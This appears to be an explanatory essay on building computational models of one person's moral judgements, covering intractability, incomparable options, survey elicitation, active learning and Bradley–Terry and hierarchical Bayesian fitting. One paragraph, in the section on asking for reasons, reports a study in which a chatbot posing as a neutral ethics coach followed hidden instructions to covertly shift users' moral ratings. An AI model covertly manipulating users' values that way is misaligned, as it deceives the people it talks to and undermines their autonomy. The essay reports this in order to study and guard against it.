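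A woman whose father has had a fall has 20 possible actions, such as moving him into her house, hiring a carer, selling his flat, cutting her working hours or asking her brother for money. She is a consequentialist, so she wants the plan with the best outcome. Stenseke makes the problem as easy as possible by assuming an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan's outcome. If she can take only one action, she needs to consult the oracle 20 times. If she can take one or two, she needs to consult it 210 times. If she can take any number, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) plans to check, including doing nothing.

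She can't avoid this by scoring each action separately and adding the scores, because the value of one action depends on which others she takes. A carer is very valuable if her father stays in his flat, but much less so if he moves in with her. If adding the scores worked, she could take every action with a positive score, and 20 consultations would be enough. Dancy makes the same point about reasons, and here the dependence increases the computing time.

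A computer that evaluates a million plans per second would get through her list in about a second. With 40 possible actions it would need about 13 days, and with 60 about 36,500 years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more actions in the same time. Order also matters, since selling the flat before telling her father isn't the same as telling him first. If she counts every order as a separate plan, 20 actions give about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans, which would take the same computer roughly 210,000 years.

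Real life has no oracle, so a consequentialist machine would also have to predict the outcomes, which is itself hard. Stenseke finds similar problems for machines that follow moral rules and machines that learn virtues from examples. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best result possible with limited resources.

The conclusion depends on what counts as solving the problem. Stenseke mostly requires the exact optimum, on the grounds that this is what the theories prescribe, but he notes that approximations often take much less computation. Approximations can also be bad, so someone has to decide how far from the optimum is acceptable. He also notes that intractability doesn't matter when the input is small. If a kidney program only ever chooses between two patients, it doesn't matter whether the comparison would be intractable with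 60. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for developing moral machines "bottom-up", with careful attention to the human practices in which they will operate. A narrow practice often also limits the number of options.

There is a better reply for a personal moral model. The woman considers three or four plans, not a million, rejects one because her father would hate it, and decides by the weekend, using common mental shortcuts. Her brain is limited by the same combinatorial explosion as any computer, so she must reach her verdict by a process that a physical system can complete in a few days. A model of her has to reproduce the result of that process. If it found the true optimum among the million plans, it would often disagree with her, even though she is a sincere consequentialist. Imitating a person may therefore be much easier than computing the theory she believes in.

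Reasoning by analogy can run into the same problem. MoralDM, an earlier computer model of moral decisions, compared each new case with every case it knew. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* points out that this becomes intractable, and is psychologically implausible, with as many cases as a human being knows. The paper instead explores generalisations drawn from many cases, an approach that is both more efficient and closer to how people think.

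The reply works best when the model's target is what the woman does or says. If the target is what she would judge with full information and unlimited reflection, the model again has to consider the million plans, because an ideally informed version of her would know about the good plans she never thought of. A designer could choose a target in between, such as what she would decide if someone showed her the ten most promising plans, but a harder target generally needs more computation.

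There is also the question of how many examples a program needs to learn her morality. Stenseke gives a standard result from learning theory:

n = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate models, ε is the acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leads to a worse model, and n is the number of labelled examples that suffices. Savulescu and Maslen's scheme has 2.4 billion possible profiles. For 90% accuracy with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), the formula gives about 246 examples. Each possible exception adds only about seven more. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so having a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make the task hopeless.

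These figures assume that one of the candidates matches her exactly, that her answers contain no mistakes, and that the examples are a random sample of the kind of cases the model will face later. These assumptions don't quite hold for real people. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to find a candidate that fits the answers, which can be intractable even when a good one exists. But Stenseke acknowledges that machine learning often works far better in practice than theory can explain, so the pessimistic results are a poor guide to how well a particular system will do.

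### Neither better, worse nor equal

Even a fast program with plenty of data will misrepresent a person if its output can't express what she thinks. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. The usual evidence is that improving one option slightly often doesn't settle which is better, as with the slightly higher salary in the choice between two countries.

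Philosophers disagree about these cases. Some say that the options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. Chang says that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the better creative artist, and they aren't equally good either. Mozart is clearly better than a terrible painter, so those two are comparable. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from the terrible one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small difference in talent can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics such as John Broome think it may just be vague which of the two is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

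All of these views are a problem for a model that gives each option a single score. For the woman who is unconscious after an accident, the operation would give six more years of life than refusing it, but she would depend on her daughter. Suppose she can't rank the two options, and still couldn't if the operation gave her an extra month of life. The model must give the original operation and refusal equal scores, because otherwise it would rank one above the other. The operation with the extra month is better than the original, so it must score higher than both. The model would then predict that she would choose it, even though she can't rank it against refusing. More data won't help, because no set of scores can match her judgements.

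A partial order does avoid it. This is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked, but if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. The model can store "the longer operation is better than the shorter one" without storing how either compares with refusing. But a list of rankings alone gives no way to rank options that aren't on it.

A set of utility functions does extend to new options. A utility function gives every option a score, and the model keeps many of them at once. It ranks one option above another only if every function in the set agrees. For example, let w be the number of years of life that the woman would give up to avoid depending on her daughter, and suppose that her views don't settle it more precisely than somewhere between 4 and 8. The value of the operation compared with refusing it is then 6 − w, with these results:

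| Operation | Value compared with refusing | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 more years | −2 to 2 | Undecided |
| 6 years and 1 month more | −1.92 to 2.08 | Undecided |
| 9 more years | 1 to 5 | Operate |

The model still ranks the second operation above the first, because the second is better for every value of w. Replacing a partial order with a set of complete rankings loses no information, at least for a finite list of options. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that every partial order consists of exactly the comparisons between pairs of options on which some set of complete rankings agree.

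Averaging the set to simplify it brings the original problem back. The average of w is 6, which makes the operation and refusal exactly equal, so one extra month can change whether a surgeon operates on her.

A simpler fix is to give each option a range of scores and rank one above another only when its whole range is higher. This handles some gaps but not all. Suppose the woman also prefers refusing with good pain relief to refusing without it, but can't rank either refusal against either operation. Because she prefers the longer operation to the shorter one, the bottom of its range must be above the top of the shorter one's. She can't rank the longer operation against refusing without pain relief, so the top of that refusal's range must be at least as high as the bottom of the longer operation's. She prefers refusing with pain relief, so the bottom of its range must be higher still. That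 puts its whole range above the shorter operation's, so the method ranks two options that she can't. Ranges fail because they treat the uncertainty in each option separately, while in the woman's case the same unsettled w affects both operations.

Designers can also let the model return "undecided" as an answer, but they should then distinguish two reasons for it. The set of utility functions can be wide because the woman hasn't made up her mind or because the model has too little data about her. More questions would narrow the set only if the model lacks data. A hospital that gets "undecided" needs to know whether to look for more evidence of her wishes or accept that she had no settled view.

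A model can represent such gaps without assuming any one account of what they are. For Broome, each function in the set can stand for one way of making a vague comparison precise. For those who believe in incomparability, disagreement between the functions marks a missing relation between the options. A partial order does not distinguish options that Chang would call "on a par" from incomparable ones, but designers could add a separate label. Chang also holds that a person who faces options on a par can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a reason to choose it. If Chang is right, the model could not have predicted the woman's choice from any record of her earlier values, and "undecided" was the accurate answer until she committed herself.

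All of these representations are ordinary data structures, so incomparability is an objection to scoring every option with one number, not to computing a person's judgements. But to tell whether she finds two options incomparable or equally good, designers have to improve one slightly and ask her again.

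## Drawing moral judgements out of a person

Designers who have chosen a target and a form of model still need evidence about the particular person, and elicitation is any procedure for getting it. O'Neill and colleagues list five possibilities: surveys, questions aimed at gaps in the model, observation of what the person does, inference from other people's behaviour, and the person's feedback on recommendations. They call some of these "quite futuristic" and describe current efforts as very rudimentary.

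### Five sources of evidence

A survey can collect a person's priorities, the considerations she thinks relevant in some situation, or her verdicts on particular scenarios. O'Neill and colleagues imagine much more elaborate versions of two existing surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers general considerations such as harm and loyalty, and in Moral Machine people choose whom a car with failed brakes should hit. General questions produce a list of values and scenarios produce labelled cases, and the two have opposite weaknesses. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, cite earlier work arguing that people's values are generally stable but that people apply them unstably. A woman may say every year that she cares about animals, but a program couldn't work out from that whether to buy the expensive eggs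 when her son needs money. Her verdict on the eggs would settle it, but she might give a different one next month.

Targeted questions depend on what the model already contains. If the woman's answers cover eggs and chicken but not fish, the program asks about fish, and her answer narrows the range of models that fit her. This saves her time. But the program can only look for gaps it can represent. If it has no feature for how workers are paid, it won't ask about pay, even if she cares about it a great deal.

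Observing behaviour takes none of the person's time, and the choices have real stakes. The AI infers the person's values from a record of purchases or other actions. This can go wrong, as in O'Neill and colleagues' example of Flora, who might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and then order the roast beef because it sounds delicious. The record would include her order but not her conclusion about what she ought to do. Such a record also contains only decisions the person has actually faced.

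A program can fill some of these gaps with data about other people. Suppose that 90 out of 100 shoppers who buy free-range eggs also refuse to buy veal. The program can then guess, before the woman has ever seen veal, that she will refuse it. That is a sensible first guess, but it will be wrong for one such shopper in ten. Data from another million shoppers would make the 90% figure more precise, but only more information about her can show which group she belongs to.

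With feedback, the program makes a recommendation and she accepts, rejects or corrects it. O'Neill and colleagues compare this to two machine learning techniques, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour, and reward modelling, which trains a program to predict her evaluations. Feedback directly addresses the program's own mistakes, but acceptance is hard to interpret. If she accepts an order that includes eggs, she may approve of them or may not have looked. She also can't correct a recommendation she never gets. If the program wrongly concludes in the first week that she won't eat fish, it will stop suggesting fish, and her feedback won't reveal the mistake. Designers could have it occasionally suggest things it expects her to refuse, but this wouldn't be acceptable for decisions as serious as surgery.

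### One patient or the other

Researchers who want a numerical model often use a kind of survey question called a pairwise comparison, which asks a person to choose between two described options. Keswani and colleagues reproduce an example from a study of kidney allocation, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024):

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 |
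| Elderly dependants | 3 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 |

Each row is a feature, or one described property of an option. If a participant chooses A by adding up weighted features, then three dependants and four extra years of waiting together matter more to her than 20 weekly hours of work. Her answer doesn't show how much she values years of life, because both patients would gain 25. It also doesn't show whether the dependants or the waiting mattered more. To separate those two, the researchers need more pairs, and then a method for turning all the answers into weights.

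The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Eight features with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 possible patients and 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 possible pairs. A session in the kidney study had 60 comparisons, so a participant would need 544 sessions to compare every pair.

Researchers avoid this by making assumptions about how people judge. If they assume that people ignore the features two patients share, the 32,640 pairs reduce to 3,280 distinct questions. But this assumption is false for some people. Keswani and colleagues describe someone who gives more weight to a patient's dependants if the patient is young. She may favour the patient with dependants when both are young and toss a coin when both are old, even though the difference between the patients is the same.

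If we make the stronger assumption that each feature adds a fixed amount to a patient's score, we have only eight weights to find and need far fewer questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports that about 40 comparisons were enough to learn accurate scores for its users. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted separate parameters for each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine voters from 18,254,285 comparisons. That is about 14 per voter, too few to support much detail about anyone. This may not matter much in a voting system, because errors about individual voters can partly cancel out when the system combines them. But a personal model has only one voter, so its errors can't cancel out this way.

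Designers also choose the range of each feature, which affects what a participant seems to care about. Suppose a participant gives 2 points for each year of waiting and 1 point for each year of life gained. If the patients' waiting times differ by up to 5 years and their life gains by up to 25, waiting can shift the comparison by at most 10 points and life gain by 25. She will seem to care mostly about life gain. If the designers had limited the difference in life gain to 4 years, she would seem to care mostly about waiting. A model could recover the correct weights from either survey, but neither would contain evidence about how she would judge a patient who has waited 15 years. She might think that such a patient should come first regardless of the other features.

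Researchers also have to choose what the two options in a comparison are. The heart transplant study asked users to compare the outcomes of allocation rather than individual allocation decisions, in order to learn people's ends from their answers and leave the means to an optimiser. The resulting policy achieved 95% of the best utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. This is an impressive result for the optimiser, but the elicited scores define "utility" here, so the comparison can't show whether the elicitation got people's values right.

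### Whether she may decline to choose

The kidney question allows two answers, A or B. In the standard mathematical set-up that Keswani and colleagues describe, the program records a 1 if the first patient scores higher and a 0 otherwise, so it stores a tie as a preference for the second patient. A participant who has no view will still choose an answer, and her guess enters the data as a moral judgement.

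Making people choose has some advantages. Each question produces usable data, and participants can't skip the hard cases, which are often the informative ones. If they could answer "undecided", many would probably do so just to finish the survey faster. Some real decisions also force a choice, as when a surgeon has one kidney to transplant and several patients who need it.

A model can't learn to leave options unranked if its data never include a refusal to rank them. An "undecided" button helps somewhat, but it doesn't distinguish ties from pairs that the participant can't rank. She may also press it because she wants to know something that isn't on the screen. Designers could then ask her what is missing.

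"Neither" is different again because it rejects the options. Someone might think that any ranking of these two patients is unfair and that the hospital should hold a lottery. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a related argument about the algorithms that assign pupils to schools, which is that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. A parent can rank five schools, for example, but can't use the ranking to say that the bad ones should be better. If a personal model records only which patient someone chooses, it misses her objection to the scheme, which may be her strongest moral view about the case.

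### Choosing the next question

With so few questions available, the choice of questions matters. Random pairs are often uninformative. In the example with eight features, 6,305 of the 32,640 pairs (about 19%) contain one patient who is better on every feature where the two differ. A program can predict those answers from whether each feature counts for or against a patient, without the weights.

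Active learning means choosing each question in light of the previous answers, to gain as much information as possible. Suppose that A would gain ten more years of life than B, but B has waited longer, and the program is meant to find how much longer B must have waited for the participant to choose him. The program treats this threshold as a whole number of years from 1 to 16. In its first question, B has waited 8 years longer. If she chooses B, the threshold is 8 or less, and if she chooses A, it is 9 or more. By halving the range each time, the program finds the threshold in four questions.

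This efficiency makes the method fragile. Suppose her threshold is 11 but she misreads the first question and picks B. The next questions are about 4, 6 and 7 years. She correctly picks A each time, so the program sets her threshold at 8. It never tests 9 or 10 years, either of which would have exposed the mistake. Random questions would be slower but might well have included one of those. The same thing happens if she answers the first question sincerely and then changes her mind.

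Keswani and colleagues tested two more sophisticated versions. One finds the weights that best fit the answers so far, then presents the pair whose scores under those weights are closest. The other is Bayesian. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible models and picks the question whose answer should best narrow down which model is right.

When the program's forecast is close to 50–50, a question is useful only if the candidate models make different predictions. Suppose two equally likely models of a person remain. For one pair of patients, the first model gives a 90% chance that she will choose A, and the second gives a 90% chance that she will choose B. For another pair, both models give a 50% chance of each. The program's overall forecast is 50–50 for both pairs. Her answer about the first pair would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average about which model is right, where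 one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The other 0.47 bits or so of uncertainty come from randomness in her answers that would remain even if the program knew which model was right. Her answer about the second pair would provide no information about which model is right, because both models give each answer the same probability.

### When the assumptions fail

Keswani and colleagues point out that active learning assumes that the person's preferences are stable, that the program is fitting the right kind of model, and that her answers contain limited noise. They broke each assumption using simulated people whose true preferences they knew. In each setting they simulated 50 people, mostly with randomly chosen weights, and asked up to 50 questions. They tested the models on 1,000 new comparisons and compared both versions of active learning with random questions.

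To test the methods on unstable preferences, they changed a simulated person's preferences partway through. Some simulated people first weighed all the features, then used only the most important one, as real people may do to save effort. With five features and a change after 10 answers, the Bayesian version overtook random questions within another 10 answers, on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, neither version did better than random questions at any point after the change, and sometimes they did worse. Answers from before the change still influenced which questions were chosen after it. Performance suffered most when the preferences changed completely.

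The second assumption fails if, say, the program fits a weighted sum to someone who thinks in if-then rules. She might prioritise patients over 50 without caring whether they are 55 or 75. In such cases, active learning had little or no advantage over random questions. It remained useful when judgements involved a few interactions between features, like the one between youth and dependants, but accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew. Accuracy also fell when the simulated people used features the program had no access to, because no choice of questions can reveal the weight of a feature that the questions never include.

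The effect of noise depended on its source. In some simulations, the person had fixed weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer, mostly when the two patients were nearly tied. The Bayesian version still did better than random questions, even with a lot of noise. In other simulations, the person's weights varied around an average from one question to the next, and active learning had almost no advantage. The distinction matters because both kinds of noise look similar to an observer, who sees the person give different answers to similar questions.

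Real people seem to have at least some of these problems. In the kidney study, participants answered comparisons in ten daily sessions, and for many of them the weights that best explained their answers varied significantly between sessions. That looks more like changing weights than accidental wrong answers. Still, the simulations may be too pessimistic in one respect. Because their weights are random, a simulated person is as likely to count urgency against a patient as in the patient's favour, while almost everyone agrees on which way it should count. A program that started from this agreement would have less to learn. The heart transplant study also offers some encouraging evidence from real users. Its algorithm uses cutting planes, where each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights, and according to the study, the algorithm substantially reduced the number of questions.

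Keswani and colleagues suggest that a program could ignore the first few answers, give more weight to recent ones, or allow for interactions by default. But most of these fixes require designers to know in advance which problem they face. Discarding early answers, for example, helps if a person is still making up her mind but wastes good data if she has already done so. Keswani and colleagues also call for experiments that compare active and random questions on human participants.

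### Asking for reasons

A forced choice doesn't record why the person made it. In the kidney example, one participant may see ten hours of work a week as a sign of laziness, and another as a sign that the patient is very ill. If the first therefore favours patients who work more and the second favours those who work less, the model will at least give work a different weight for each participant. But those weights won't show that the first would change her mind if she learned that the patient's illness prevents him from working.

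Interviewing people lets them mention considerations that no designer had listed. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used interviews to study how lay people think hospitals should allocate kidneys, with participants who varied in age, politics, education and experience of kidney problems. The audio journals in the Templeton-funded project could also bring out unlisted considerations, over a longer period, and its researchers can check the journals against the same people's choices in dilemmas.

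Interviews take a lot of an interviewer's time, which is one reason to use a chatbot. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed one such method, Moral Graph Elicitation, in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A language model talks to a participant about a difficult question, such as how a chatbot should advise a girl who is considering an abortion. It tries to get past slogans to what the participant would pay attention to in making a good choice, and writes the result on a "values card". Participants later judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given context would have become wiser, and these judgements link the cards into a graph. The graph combines many people's views, so it isn't a personal model, but a single participant's cards could form part of one. Unlike a weight on "years waiting", a card records what the participant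 would look for in a situation. But it doesn't show how she would trade one value off against another, so a program would still need her judgements about cases.

Some evidence suggests that people's reasons improve prediction less than one might expect. The heart transplant study collected written explanations from its users and gave them to methods based on language models. None of these methods predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than the simple weighted sum. This counts against the idea that explanations are an easy way to improve prediction, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of case. If the held-out comparisons describe options with the same features as the earlier ones, they don't test whether a method can predict how a user would respond to a feature that she mentioned and the designers left out.

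A conversation can also change the views it is supposed to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that presented itself as a neutral ethics coach and discussed an immoral event with each user for about five minutes. Its hidden instructions were to use questions and comparisons to push the user's rating of the event, on a scale from 1 to 9, towards the other side of the midpoint without revealing the direction. The paper reports that these conversations produced lasting changes in users' moral values. An honest interviewer without such instructions would presumably have a smaller effect, but it would still have to choose which considerations to raise, and a user could not easily tell if they had been given a persuasive version instead. Designers could reduce the risk by recording the user's verdict before the conversation as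 well as after it.

### Who writes the questions

Even a survey with no interviewer reflects the people who wrote it. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral*, a paper from August 2026, examines systems that learn a policy from many people's votes on hypothetical dilemmas. The paper points out that before anyone votes, developers choose which features to include, which voters to sample and how to frame the questions.

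Two of these apply directly to a personal model. The list of features could mislead a program about the transplant surgeon, who cares about waiting time only as a sign of how long a patient has been ill. If a survey includes waiting time but not length of illness, then even if she answers every question honestly, the program can learn a large weight for waiting time, predict her survey answers almost perfectly, and still wrongly choose Joseph over Martin. Framing could also mislead the program. "Works 10 hours a week" and "is too ill to work more than 10 hours a week" might describe the same patient but would probably get different answers.

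Sampling matters less directly for a personal model, because the model is meant to represent only one person. It still matters when a program uses other people's data to guess that person's views, or when a majority of survey participants decides which features are relevant enough to include.

Mushkani (2026) argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that representing more values or more users is not enough, because AI systems also define what counts as a feature, a harm, a benefit or valid evidence. He uses "ontological flattening" to mean converting contested meanings into a restricted technical category and then treating that category as neutral. "Elderly dependants: 3" is a fair example. One participant may think of a daughter who nurses her parents every day, and another of a son who sends money home. The survey uses the same number for both, and neither participant can object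 by choosing A or B.

Designers could let each person add her own features and rewrite the ones she is given. This seems worth doing, especially for the few considerations she cares about most, but it makes the task harder. A ninth two-valued feature doubles the number of possible patients to 512 and roughly quadruples the number of pairs to 130,816. If she is the only person who uses that feature, other people's answers can't help estimate its weight.

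## Fitting a model to one person's choices

Once a woman has answered a set of questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, a program has to turn her answers into a rule that predicts her choice between two patients she has never seen. Most researchers use some version of the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to analyse paired comparisons. It gives each option a score, and the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores.

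The original model gives each item a score of its own, so it can't predict anything about a new patient. The usual fix is to calculate the score from the patient's features. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, apply this version to kidney patients. If p is the chance that the woman chooses A, and each w is the weight she gives to one feature, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + wₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ)

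The left side is the log odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that she chooses A to the chance that she doesn't. The right side takes A's value minus B's value on each feature, multiplies it by that feature's weight, and adds up the results. This is the same as giving each patient a total score and subtracting B's from A's.

Suppose her weights are +0.6 for each dependant, +0.08 for each year of life gained and −0.3 for each alcoholic drink per day (all three are invented):

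| | Weight | Patient A | A's points | Patient B | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependants | +0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Years of life gained | +0.08 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Drinks per day | −0.3 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1.1 | | 1.6 |

The log odds are 1.1 − 1.6 = −0.5, so the odds are e^−0.5, or about 0.61 to 1, and the chance that she chooses A is 38%. If the program has to give a verdict, it picks B.

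### What the numbers assume about her

Each weight is a fairly strong claim. The 0.6 means every dependant multiplies the odds of choosing a patient by about 1.8, and a second dependant counts exactly as much as the first. The 0.08 means an extra year matters to her equally whether the transplant would give the patient 2 years or 40. The −0.3 means each daily drink lowers the odds by about a quarter, whether or not the patient has children at home. Any feature missing from the formula has a weight of zero, as if she didn't care about it.

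The ratios between the weights are the rates at which she trades one factor for another. One dependant counts as much as 7.5 years of life (0.6 / 0.08) and offsets two daily drinks. A researcher could tell her these rates, and she might well reject them.

The overall size of the weights describes how closely her choices follow the scores. Doubling all three weights would keep the rates of exchange the same but lower the chance that she chooses A from 38% to 27%. The probabilities therefore don't measure amounts of value. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* criticises an earlier kidney-exchange system on this point. People might choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time because the choice is easy, not because saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

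The 38% is also ambiguous. The woman might be torn and choose A 38 times out of 100. Or she might have a firm view that depends on something the formula leaves out, such as whether the drinker has stopped drinking, in which case the 38% reflects only the model's missing information.

Finally, the formula assumes that her choices are consistent with one another. If she chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both log odds are 1, so the log odds for A over C must be 2, which means she chooses A over C 88% of the time. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) prove that something like this follows from rather mild conditions, mainly that the order of presentation makes no difference and that the first two probabilities are enough to calculate the third. They acknowledge that people sometimes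 violate even these conditions. Adding up weighted features is a separate and much stronger assumption that the proof does not support.

### Finding the weights

The standard method, logistic regression, finds the weights that make the woman's answers as probable as possible. Suppose she has given three answers. One set of weights gives them probabilities of 0.62, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to about 0.35. Another set gives them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.27, so the first set fits better.

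The software starts with one set of weights, compares its forecasts with her answers, and adjusts the weights, so it doesn't have to try every set. In the example above, the forecast for A was 38%. If she chooses A, the forecast was too low by 0.62. The software multiplies this error by the difference between the patients on each feature (+2 dependants, −10 years, +3 drinks) and by a small step size, say 0.001, and adds the results to the weights. The weight on dependants rises from 0.6 to 0.601, the weight on years falls from 0.08 to 0.074, and the weight on drinks moves from −0.3 to −0.298. The forecast for A is now 39%. The software repeats this for all her answers together until the errors balance out. For this model the fit has only one peak, so the software can't get stuck on a second-best set of weights.

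This works well when there are many more answers than weights. With few answers, there may be no best-fitting weights. Suppose the woman answers eight questions and chooses the patient with more dependants every time. A weight of 5 on dependants fits her answers better than a weight of 2, and a weight of 50 fits better still, so the software keeps raising the weight until something stops it. The model would then predict her next choice with near certainty from just eight answers. Designers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights, which pulls every weight toward zero, and so toward the moral view that the feature doesn't matter.

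### Fourteen answers each

The Moral Machine data are an extreme case of this problem, with only about 14 answers from each voter. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter's answers, then averaged the individual models into one. Thurstone–Mosteller is closely related to Bradley–Terry, but it replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. After rescaling, both curves give patient A about 38%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

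The number of weights matters much more. Each option had 23 features: whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of 20 character types (a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a dog and so on), and the total number of characters. With 23 weights and 14 answers, some set of weights will usually fit the answers perfectly, even if the voter tossed a coin each time, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model describes the voter.

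The paper's accuracy figures measure how often two group decisions agree. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and ten features, a vote among the learned models picked the same winner out of five options as a vote among the true models 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. On real Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Neither result tests a prediction against a real voter's answer. The paper acknowledges that 14 comparisons may not be enough for truly accurate individual models, and suggests two remedies, asking each person far more questions and using what other people's answers reveal.

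### Starting from the group

A hierarchical Bayesian model borrows from other people in a disciplined way. It treats each person's weights as a draw from the distribution of weights in some group:

(one person's weights) ~ Normal(group average, group spread)

Before the woman answers anything, the model's best estimate of her weights is the group average. As her answers come in, the estimate moves toward the weights that fit them. A few answers are enough to move it if people in the group disagree widely about how much weight to give dependants, but it takes many more if nearly everyone gives them a similar weight. The software uses everyone's answers to estimate the group average, the spread around it and each person's weights at the same time.

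The spread also includes correlations between weights. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a culture that values infants highly and so probably values pregnancy highly too. If a person's answers show that she gives infants a large weight, the model can raise its estimate of the weight she gives pregnant women before she answers any questions about them.

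Kim and colleagues tested this on the Moral Machine. They first reduced the site's characters to 18 abstract features, so that "old man" became "old" and "male", and a choice about an old man could provide evidence about old women. They then drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 who had each judged at least 13 dilemmas, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five.

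Kim and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones. Two gave everybody the same weights, one on the original characters and the other on the abstract features. The third gave each person separate weights but learned nothing about one person from another. All the models except the third improved as the sample grew. Kim and colleagues report that the hierarchical model gained from both the individual weights and the connection to the group.

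The most important comparison for a personal moral model is with the model that uses shared weights on abstract features. That model contains nothing personal and is close to a population baseline, so a gain over it means that a person's eight answers carried some usable information about that person in particular. This is encouraging, given that there were more than twice as many weights as answers.

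Kim and colleagues varied the number of people in the sample but kept the number of answers per person at eight, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy rises as one person answers more questions. They also tested people only on further dilemmas about cars, and left for future work whether the method transfers to other kinds of dilemma. That matters to anyone who wants the same software to order their groceries and speak for them in hospital.

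Response times also support the model's probabilities. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over the dilemmas where the model's forecast was close to 50–50, which suggests that these were roughly the cases they found hard.

### The pull toward the average

Using data from a group to help estimate one person's weights makes the estimates less accurate for people with unusual views. Suppose that in some group the average weight on dependants is +0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. One woman's weight is −0.4, because she thinks that a patient with a family has people to look after him, while a patient who lives alone has only the hospital. Suppose also that 15 answers give an estimate of her weight with a standard error of 0.8, and that the error halves each time the number of answers quadruples.

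The model combines the group average with her own answers, and each counts in proportion to one over its squared error. With 15 answers, the group counts 1/0.4² = 6.25 and her answers count 1/0.8² = 1.56, so her answers get 20% of the say. If they point to exactly −0.4, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = +0.4:

| Answers from her | Share that depends on her answers | Estimated weight on dependants |
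|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | +0.4 |
| 60 | 50% | +0.1 |
| 240 | 80% | −0.2 |

She counts dependants against a patient, but with these numbers the model counts them in the patient's favour until she has answered 90 questions. After 15 answers, it assigns a probability of about 87% to her weight on dependants being positive.

The method still works well for most people. If someone's true weight is exactly average, borrowing reduces the typical error after 15 answers from 0.8 to 0.16. It reduces the error for everyone within about 2.45 standard deviations of the average, which is all but one person in 70. The woman is just outside that range, but even her typical error is about the same with or without borrowing, because 15 answers alone are such poor evidence.

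Without the group, bad luck in her answers would give her weight the wrong sign, reversing her view of dependants, about 31% of the time, compared with about 99% when the group is included. A company that looked only at average error would see no difference between the two models.

The one-in-70 figure also applies to each single weight. If a model has 18 weights, and people's positions on them are independent, about 23% of people will be outside the range on at least one. Real weights are correlated, so the true share could be quite different, but someone whose views are mostly typical can still hold an unusual one. Correlations can also distort the estimates. If someone values infants highly but gives pregnancy no special weight, the model will assign her a pregnancy weight she never expressed, because most people who share her view of infants also care about pregnancy.

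With so few answers, a model has to start from some assumption. Hierarchical models assume that people are mostly like other people, which seems better for the average user than assuming that no feature matters. That argument is weaker for a product meant to represent people whom the majority view doesn't fit.

Kim and colleagues report accuracy across all the people they sampled, and that figure can rise even if predictions for a minority get worse. Keswani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from kidney choices. They fitted a separate neural model to each of 404 people, who had answered 60 comparisons in each of at least three sessions. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on half of everybody's answers pooled together. The pooled model made more errors than the personal ones in all four groups of participants, which suggests that people differ enough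 that a single model predicts their choices badly. But the comparison isn't a clean test of borrowing, because the personal models learned from 80% of a participant's answers rather than half, GPT-2 is a different kind of model, and pooling erases individual differences that a hierarchical model would keep.

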